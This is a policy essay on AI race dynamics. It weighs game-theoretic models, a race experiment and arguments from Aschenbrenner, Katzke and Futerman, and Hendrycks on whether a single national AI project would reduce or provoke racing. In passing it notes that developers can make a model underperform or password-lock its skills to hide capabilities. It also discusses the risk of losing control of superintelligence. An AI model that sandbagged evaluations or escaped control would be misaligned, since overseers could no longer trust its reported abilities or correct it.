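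They also found that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. This exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer seems minor, since at enmity 0.5 five teams become safer than two only once the risk has fallen to about 5 per cent. Their general advice is to encourage groups to merge, and to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

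### How long would each lab wait?

In Armstrong's model, teams make a single choice and time plays no role. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time by modeling the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Going slower helps because it gives safety research longer to accumulate before the most dangerous systems arrive.

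The central quantity is the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A racing lab accepts the delay only if that value reaches a hurdle:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience for profit. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

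The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by finishing a month sooner. It gains *r* from earlier profits and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds against its rivals. Against these gains, it weighs only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, the part its own research affects. Multiplying through by *N* gives the hurdle. A common rule on research speed would change every lab's pace together, so the decision would account for the whole hazard and no lab would improve its odds, which leaves a hurdle of only *r*.

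With three labs, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The first term is then 0.75 per cent a month and the second is 7.5 per cent. The total, about 8.3 per cent a month, is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, and most of it comes from competition for the prize.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
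| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Putting *N* = 1 into the formula also gives *r*, so a single merged lab would choose the same pace as labs under a common rule. But a government would have to spend nearly six years doing almost no capability research to bring the risk down to 6 per cent. If it were willing to wait only one extra year, the risk would be 47 per cent, barely lower than with two labs racing.

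These percentages come from a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the three labs and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would put half their compute into research. In a second version, the risk starts at 25 per cent and a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes labs race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but for risk in general rather than for a full-speed race.

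Two of the model's simplifications matter especially for a national project. The model leaves out foreign rivals, so the 6 per cent figure applies to a country without any. If a foreign programme counted as another lab, a national project would still be in a two-way race. The model also keeps each lab's compute fixed when the number of labs changes, whereas a merged project would presumably pool its members' chips and could therefore move faster.

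Having fewer labs may not slow each lab down. The table assumes that the industry's hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. The hurdle then peaks at three labs. By the formula, it is about 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each lab would face about the same hurdle with five labs as with two. Total risk still rises with the number of labs across the cases calculated, from one to five, because more labs are doing dangerous work. In this version, a merger helps mainly by reducing the number of labs where something can go wrong.

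Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, the industry has fixed resources, and splitting them among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the model has every firm racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

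### Can two competitors slow down together?

Merging each country's developers into one would still leave at least two competitors, so the effect on racing depends largely on how two competitors behave. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two self-interested firms would slow down without government intervention. They think the answer might also apply to the United States and China.

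The two firms in the model watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. No disaster can happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Whether they race depends on how dangerous that exposure is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Keeping pace with safety ("pacing") can be stable if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing can be stable if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α. Between those limits either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one numerical example the limits are 0.5 and 1, the hazard is 0.9, and both firms would be better off pacing.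 But a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once, which is enough to keep the race going.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Firms use their best models internally before releasing them, so a firm could build up a lead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the rival notices soon enough. They suggest having outside evaluators work inside a company and report its progress before it releases a model.

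This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, but Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. The second model looks closer to real AI development, which takes years and includes many releases.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a bleaker model, also with two players, in which the race is already under way and the loser gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. Greater danger therefore deters neither player, and it widens the range of conditions in which both deploy at an expected loss.

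The two models differ on whether one player's restraint can change the outcome. In Tan's model, the rival will accelerate anyway, so waiting gives no protection. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a rival may respond to a pause by pausing too. If two governments both believed Tan's version, replacing a dozen companies with two national projects would not make them race less.

A large lead does not necessarily prevent racing either. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are close to parity and fear each other's victory more than disaster, and both pause when they fear disaster enough. But under some conditions the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake. A domestic merger could give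 a rival that chance if it produced a comfortable lead and a project cautious enough to pause.

### What people did in an experimental race

All these models assume that decision-makers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people played a simple race. They analysed 338 online participants from 172 pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending it. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied.

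A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The results in the paper's title come from exploratory analysis that the researchers did afterwards.

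The clearest pattern in that analysis is imitation. When a player was level and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. The effect of being ahead or behind is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each step of lead slightly raised the estimated odds.

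The imitation result fits the idea that a competitor's recklessness spreads, and gives some support to Fudenberg and Koh's view that people respond to what they see. The experiment always had two players, so it does not test whether fewer developers race less. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the catastrophe in the models would fall on everyone.

### Competing to be safer

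The models treat safety as a cost, but it sometimes helps a company compete. Customers do not want an AI agent that deletes their files, for example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety spending is often hard to separate from spending on product quality, and therefore expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. A merger would remove this pressure to invest in safety along with the pressure to cut corners.

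The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. The same article contends that frontier companies neglect the forward-looking research needed for rare but extreme risks, because the race for market share keeps them focused on short-term goals. Customers can see which model makes fewer mistakes, but they can hardly tell which company is less likely to lose control of a system it has not built yet. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* leaves open whether such "races to the top" outweigh races to the bottom. It predicts that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers but finds the effect on racing with China unclear, since the United States might speed up or slow down and China might speed up too.

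### A common rule instead of a merger

Even if fewer independent decisions about speed and safety would reduce the danger, a state could get that result without owning any laboratories. In the earlier example, the two home developers are at 1.0 and 0.9, and the foreign rival is at 0.6. Suppose the government requires both home developers to keep their safety at 0.8 or above instead of merging them. The stronger one then scores 0.2. To overtake it, the foreign rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, and winning that way would be worth no more to it than losing to a careful leader. The home leader therefore wins at a safety of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, the same as with the merger.

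In Gan's model, too, a common rule and a single lab face the same hurdle, but the rule must bind every lab to have its full effect. If one of three labs slowed to the common-rule pace alone, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the full rule achieves. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before. The Chicago researchers are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. According to UChicago Harris, their model implies that competitors should slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution.

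The best argument for a merger is that a single project has no separate companies to police. Under Gan's common rule, every lab would gain by secretly speeding up, and the government would have to detect it. Companies that agree on a pace among themselves may also break competition law. The enforcement argument depends on how well governments can inspect laboratories, which cannot be determined from the race models.

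The two approaches lead to different outcomes if the foreign rival catches up. If it reaches 0.9 and the home government keeps its safety rule, the rival can win with a safety of just under 0.7. The home country then loses the race, and the risk of disaster is about 30 per cent. A merged project free to cut its own safety would win, at a risk of 80 per cent. With enmity at 0.5, the home country is better off losing, because it values that outcome at 0.35 and a dangerous victory at 0.2. With enmity at 1, it prefers the dangerous victory, so a government that regards defeat as a catastrophe will be tempted to drop the rule when the race is closest.

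Other measures reduce racing without reducing the number of developers:

- Requiring each of three labs to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, up from 5, lowers the risk in Gan's scenario from 75 to 54 per cent. This is about as much as removing one lab, even though the labs respond by racing faster.
- Publishing every capability finding at once would slow labs to the common-rule pace, since nobody could get ahead. Real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could read them too.
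- Sharing the prize makes losing hurt less. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which the winner gives much of any enormous profit to good causes. In the merger example, if every competitor, including the foreign one, pledged 80 per cent to causes it valued as highly as its own success, the two home developers could stay separate and the leader could afford complete safety. The difficulty is that a winner might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

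A public AI programme can also help by adding a competitor, whereas a merger reduces the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can improve matters in some circumstances. UChicago Harris describes this as a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed and encourages private developers to be more careful.

So the models support the case for a government strong enough to bind its developers, which is a form of state control, though much less than ownership. They also assume that whoever runs the merged project is no more desperate to win than the companies were. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, warning that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the merger example, if the rival stays at 0.6 but state control raises enmity on both sides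 from 0.5 to 1, the winner's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the risk rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

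## Would a single national project calm rival states or provoke them?

Whether merging a country's AI developers makes a race safer depends largely on how foreign rivals respond. Supporters of an American national project expect it to give the United States a long enough lead over China to slow down without falling behind. Critics expect it to frighten China into speeding up, stealing the results or attacking. No country has tried such a project for AI, so the evidence consists mostly of arguments. Judging by those arguments, a project whose declared aim is to beat China would probably provoke it.

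### Aschenbrenner's project

The best-known case for a national project is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast. He thought officials would not leave superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) to a San Francisco start-up once they understood that it was close.

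He thought the arrangement would probably resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than an army takeover of the labs. The labs would more or less voluntarily form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner's main reason for a national project is security, which he thinks is almost enough to justify it. He doubts that a private company could withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. That would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres, and he thinks companies would need the intelligence agencies for much of this. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that a country cannot leave security until later, because essential infrastructure takes years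 to build.

He also wants a proper chain of command. If superintelligence is a weapon, leaving it to a company's chief executive is like giving that person the nuclear button. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, but in his view the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

His argument about the lead matters most for relations with China. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects a period in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, and thinks a careful country might need to pause for six months partway through. It could do that with a lead of two years but not two months. Pooling the West's scientists and chips would lengthen the lead, and a single project could then decide to use some of it for safety, whereas separate companies would first have to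 agree with one another.

To calm other countries, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it against countries that give up their own projects. But he predicts that superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. A Chinese leader who believed this and accepted the offer would be relying on a promise that the United States could break without fear of retaliation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he is too pessimistic about international cooperation and too optimistic about avoiding nuclear war.

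In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's dated predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

### Why a longer lead could mean a slower pace

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, which they call a rough research note, Hadshar and Davidson examine how merging Western developers would affect the race with China. They treat the size of the American lead as the main influence on how hard the United States races. On this view, speeding up now may let the United States go more slowly later, when AI systems are between human level and superintelligence and extra time for safety work is most valuable.

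A national project could speed up American AI development and still shrink the American lead if China speeds up more in response. Suppose that American companies would reach human-level AI in month 24 and Chinese developers in month 30, a lead of 6 months. Merging the American companies pools their compute, which saves 3 months, but the extra bureaucracy adds 1, so the American project gets there in month 22. China responds with a bigger effort of its own, which saves 4 months and gets it there in month 26. The lead falls to 4 months, and both countries reach the dangerous stage earlier, with less time to prepare for it.

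The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. All the figures below are in months.

| Scenario | Lead before | Pooled compute | Chinese speed-up | Bureaucracy and lost ideas | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 6 | +3 | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| China hardly reacts | 6 | +3 | −1 | −1 | 7 |
| Pooling helps twice as much | 6 | +6 | −4 | −1 | 7 |
| Leading researchers quit | 6 | +3 | −4 | −4 | 1 |
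| China starts a crash programme | 6 | +3 | −8 | −1 | 0 |

A merger lengthens the lead only if pooling compute saves more time than is lost to the project's own delays and China's response. For example, if pooling saves 3 months and bureaucracy adds 1, the merger helps only if China speeds up by less than 2 months. The size of the original lead doesn't affect this, but it does affect how long the project can pause without being overtaken. A project 7 months ahead could take Aschenbrenner's six-month pause and still be ahead, but one 4 months ahead would be overtaken.

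These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list as an open research question how much of a lead the United States would gain by pooling its compute. Even the existing lead is hard to measure. Testing Chinese models would not settle its size, because a developer can make a model underperform or lock its best skills behind a password.

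China's response is probably the most important unknown. Hadshar and Davidson think an American merger might prompt China to merge its own developers, and that China might do this faster and more efficiently. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more broadly that supporters of a race tend to treat China's behaviour as fixed. If China is certain to race, racing may be the right answer, but American policy can make China more likely to race. When they wrote, they did not believe the two countries were racing to AGI yet.

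China could also try to slow the United States down. Hadshar and Davidson give the example of a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that a national project would need. In the table, this would count as a further American delay, and it could last much longer than a few months.

A longer lead would not necessarily slow development either. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that has merged its companies to beat China may find it politically harder to pause at the decisive moment. If a national project were 7 months ahead but its leaders would give up only 2 of those months for safety, it would be less careful than separate companies that were 6 months ahead and were required to pause for 3.

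### Does central direction slow down new ideas?

In the example, bureaucracy and lost ideas delay the American project by only one month. The delay could be longer if Frey (2025) is right. He argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that central coordination works well when a country is catching up along a known path, but badly when nobody yet knows which path will work.

His evidence comes from the computer age. The Soviet Union concentrated its electronics industry in the planned city of Zelenograd, while many firms in Silicon Valley tried different things, and the Soviet economy fell behind. Japan's closely coordinated companies excelled at refining existing products. By 1980 its car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of its research and development went into improving processes. Japan then stalled when the most important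 innovation moved to software. French planning and Italian state-owned firms also helped those countries catch up after the war, but were poorly suited to rapid and uncertain change. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and AT&T opened markets to new firms.

These histories cover whole economies over several decades and involve many other causes, whereas a national AI project would be a single, well-funded effort lasting a few years. Frey also notes that the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space, which suggests that a state can do very well at a concentrated project with a clear goal.

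The strength of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on what AI progress still requires. Pooling should help a lot if the main need is more compute, but having fewer independent teams could slow progress if it requires new ideas. Aschenbrenner credits better algorithms with at least half of recent progress. If compute and ideas each contribute half, a merger that raised the contribution of compute by 30 per cent and cut the contribution of ideas by 30 per cent would leave the speed of progress unchanged.

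Frey's argument also applies to China, where he thinks recentralisation is already harming innovation by directing credit, licences and contracts towards politically reliable firms. But China is behind, and he thinks central coordination works well for catching up. If he is right, two rival national projects would probably help China more than the United States, because China could copy what had already worked. The United States would therefore have reason to worry about provoking a Chinese national project, even if central control slowed innovation there.

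### Would one project be harder to steal from?

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can copy the finished model. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from, other things being equal. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and attacks might come sooner and be more serious. If the project grew very large, its many employees and buildings could give spies more ways in than several smaller companies would.

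Suppose, in the same example, that stealing the weights would wipe out the whole lead. If the separate companies have a 6-month lead and China has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights, the average lead is 3 months. The merged project has a 4-month lead, so it must cut the chance of theft to 25 per cent to match that average. If it cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the average lead rises to 3.6 months. If China tries harder and the chance stays at 50 per cent, the average falls to 2 months. Whatever the average, a project that does not know whether China has its weights cannot safely use up any of its lead.

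Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the stronger protection from a merger would be more likely to stop theft by weaker groups than theft by China, because China is among the most capable would-be thieves and would have the strongest motive. They also point out that the government could provide security to several companies, or require it of them. This weakens Aschenbrenner's main argument, which explains why companies might need the government's help against foreign spies, but not why they would need to merge.

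They are unsure how a merger would affect the race with China, but their best guess is that it would intensify the race because China would speed up and try harder to steal model weights. They lean against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating if the assumptions used to justify it are true. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

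The most immediate danger is that a threatened rival attacks before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which the leader could avoid a serious risk of this:

- The rival has not noticed what superintelligence could do. In that case it is not racing, and the leader has no reason to hurry.
- The leader hides its progress. This would be difficult, because a rival can watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
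- The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning. In that case the race is close, and the leader has no spare months for safety.

The last of these is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants a lead long enough to allow caution, but the longer the lead, the less hope China has of winning and the more reason it has to attack. A 7-month lead may therefore be worse than a 4-month lead once the danger of war, which the lead calculation leaves out, is included.

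Better security creates a similar problem. Spying on the American project lets China keep pace with it, so security that stops the spying also takes away China's easiest alternative to force.

The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more dangerous, because it would be able to defeat any army. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so the AI would have to improve very quickly to give its owner such an advantage. That would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people enormous power at home.

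Supporters of a race usually accept that it is dangerous but think it unavoidable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that view, which they represent as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead propose a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows what one state gets in each game.

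| What the state does | Trust dilemma, other holds back | Trust dilemma, other races | Prisoner's dilemma, other holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the trust dilemma, if a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. It should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race. But the threshold depends on how much worse a race looks than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to believe that the other was more likely than not to hold back.

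The argument's weak point is its ranking of outcomes. A government confident that it could control its AI and that China would not dare to attack might rank winning alone above mutual restraint, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which even a fearful government would race. In this case, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as at least as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. To stop it, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

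Someone could also reject the first assumption and expect AI to change the military balance slowly. That avoids the trap, but it also removes most of the reason for a crash programme.

### What would make a project look like a threat?

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to any race, including one between private companies. Companies are already funding several efforts to build superintelligence, so China might feel threatened even without a national project. The question here is whether government control would make the threat look worse.

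Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, think a single national project would provoke rival states. They argue that private development with little government involvement looks like business as usual and does not signal that Washington intends to disempower China, so China has less reason to race or to sabotage American work. The leaders of a national project, by contrast, might themselves describe it as a weapons programme. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high for a national project and medium for private development, based on their judgement rather than measurement.

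The US government already says on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it. The site also promotes the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The programme brings 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and national laboratories.

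Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese commentary, calls the US Genesis programme the Manhattan Project of the AI era in its headline. The article explains that Genesis supports 278 separate projects in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and is not an attempt to train a bigger chatbot. The comparison came from American officials, who had used it to describe the programme's urgency and ambition. One commentary cannot show what Chinese leaders believe, but if a collection of university and laboratory projects can acquire this label, a secret programme to build superintelligence very likely would too. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

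### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under its theory of "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. If all states know this, they have little reason to try.

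Rivals have reason to interfere both because they may be at the mercy of the state that owns the project if it succeeds and because everyone is in danger if its builders lose control of it. Reassuring them is therefore harder than Aschenbrenner assumes in his offer. Even if China fully believed that the United States had peaceful intentions, it could still fear an American accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw on this theory to reject an American Manhattan Project for AI, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, recommended in 2024. They imagine its headquarters as a desert compound that would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to attack. A large share of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They argue that the plan assumes China would accept either permanent inferiority or the risk of catastrophe. They also think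 the project could cause a crisis without producing a decisive advantage. If it got ahead of China but never reached superintelligence, Beijing might still treat the attempt as a severe escalation.

They propose that governments keep the standoff from turning into a war by explaining in advance what they would regard as a threat, allowing inspections, and distinguishing dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Governments should also agree not to fortify their AI facilities, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

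Aschenbrenner wants the government to protect the project against spies and attacks as thoroughly as it can, while Hendrycks and colleagues would see heavy protection as a sign that a state was preparing to dominate. According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM requires an awkward compromise in which security is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough that rival governments can see each other's progress and interfere with it.

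### Can rivals see where the line is?

Deterrence works poorly if neither side can tell when the other has gone too far. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to several critics who raised versions of this problem.

Some objections concern timing and visibility. David Abecassis argued that AI systems might improve themselves to superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Iskander Rehman and colleagues warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold warned that sudden advances could catch governments unprepared.

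Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have already named a red line, which is large numbers of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no state has tested this threat by taking down the power grid.

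The comparison with the power grid is not very convincing. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but AI companies can automate their research gradually inside their own buildings. A rival might see a large data centre without knowing how much of the research there is still directed by people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that visibility is poor and want inspections to improve it. But inspections require cooperation, so the theory depends on spying in the early years, when mistakes seem most likely.

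Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because the worst sabotage could do is end a state's project, and the state would also lose the project by giving it up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still slow a determined state by forcing it to spend heavily on protection, and can push it towards less dangerous methods. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the original theory, under which states would not attempt to dominate at all.

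The best reply to the charge that MAIM creates these dangers is that most of them come from the race itself. States would have reasons to spy on and attack one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This reply also strengthens the case against a national project. If rivals are already tempted to attack and cannot see clearly what others are doing, a government should avoid building the facility most likely to alarm them.

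### Could a national project stop itself?

The best argument on the other side is that a national project could be easier to halt. Barnett and Scher want governments to develop the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They oppose a national project, but accept that merging developers might make it simpler to slow or stop AI work within one country, because the government would have fewer organisations to coordinate. If the project's leaders decided their strategy was too dangerous, they could redirect it to building the technology needed to enforce a halt worldwide. Some of the preparation, including protecting model weights and learning what other countries can do, would be useful for either purpose.

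China would have good reason to welcome a halt to an American national project. If it could confirm that the project had stopped, it would no longer have to fear domination or an accident.

But a project's leaders may not want to stop it even if they can. Barnett and Scher point out that noticing and solving problems both require moving slowly, which the leaders of a project built to win a race would avoid. They also expect that changing course might require the people in charge to give up power. They therefore ask what warning signs should trigger a halt, who should have the authority to order it and what would motivate them to do so. A government would need to settle these questions before the project began. If it waited until the project was a few months ahead of China, anyone who proposed a halt would be asking the government to give up the lead the project was created to win.

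## Does state control make intentions clearer and agreements easier?

Before giving up its lead, a government would want to know whether its rival was stopping too. It would need to know who on the other side could order a stop, what systems the rival had and what they were for. Strategic confusion is uncertainty about these three things. Supporters of state control expect less of it when one authority runs one programme, and this does largely make it clearer who decides. But governments usually hide more than companies do, and rivals have more reason to be suspicious of a government programme's purpose.

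### Who decides

If the United States and China each had six frontier developers, an agreement among the developers would need 12 signatures, and each signatory would have to trust 11 others. An agreement between two national projects would need two signatures. Each government could also order its own programme to comply.

At present even Americans have trouble telling who is in charge of American AI. The Cairo Review essay concludes from the withdrawal of Fable 5 that nobody has settled who may release, delay or restrict a model. A Chinese official who wanted to know whether Washington could stop an American training run would have to guess. American officials have a similar problem with China, where informal guidance makes it hard to tell a company's decision from the state's.

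A national project would remove most of the uncertainty about a state's intentions, but perhaps not for long. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a "type shift" problem, in which officials leave and those who stay may want different things once they have far more power. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirements for AI developers within hours of taking office, so a rival that knows who decides today may know little about the next administration. But uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

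A public licensing law could answer the same question without state ownership, especially if it named the official who can halt a training run.

### What exists

Companies want customers, so they advertise what their models can do. A foreign government can read the published test results, buy access and try the models itself. A government that builds AI for its own security doesn't have this commercial reason to reveal what its models can do.

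Secrecy has already grown as the US government has become more involved. For example, the government has not published its framework for frontier models. The Cairo Review essay reports that a Commerce Department page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary testing also disappeared soon after it went up. The essay argues against keeping evaluations classified as models come closer to improving themselves. Nobody has clearly defined when self-improvement begins, and any pause would have to include China, which cannot see the classified results.

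Weapons derived from AI research could be even more secret. *Demonstrating Restraint* expects the Pentagon to protect many of them as Special Access Programs, its tightest form of classification. For "waived" programmes, the Secretary of Defense can inform only a few senior members and staff of Congress's defence and intelligence committees. The paper suggests ending waivers for weapons derived from AI, but notes that a rival might take the reform as a sign that such weapons were coming.

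Companies also keep secrets. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, and as Fudenberg and Koh point out, any firm can use its best models internally before rivals learn of them. But employees of a private company can usually warn the public without going to prison, whereas an engineer who revealed a classified programme would be committing a crime. Katzke and Futerman count whistleblowers among the ways of checking compliance with an agreement.

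According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a rival would feel safe only if it believed both that the systems it knows about cannot or will not help to destroy it and that no other powerful systems exist. A single national site makes the first claim easier to check because inspectors know where to go. It does little to help them check the second, which requires tracking compute across the whole country, whoever owns it. Governments are also better than companies at secretly running a programme that breaks a signed agreement, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

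Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, since they doubt that a state could hide the data centres it would need to build superintelligence. They seem right about the biggest training runs under current methods. They accept that hiding the data centres would be easier if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites or to use much less compute.

### What it is for

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to limit one without the other. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary of *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), the effect on arms control depends on whether outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. Agreements work best when the military version is distinct and little else depends on it.

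Military and civilian uses of AI are hard to tell apart, and economies depend on the technology. The same model that helps a software firm repair its code can help an intelligence agency break into someone else's. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail, but they think superintelligence could be an exception, because building it would look different from ordinary commercial work and no economy would depend on it before it existed. They recommend keeping the computers that train superintelligence away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one set without learning about the other.

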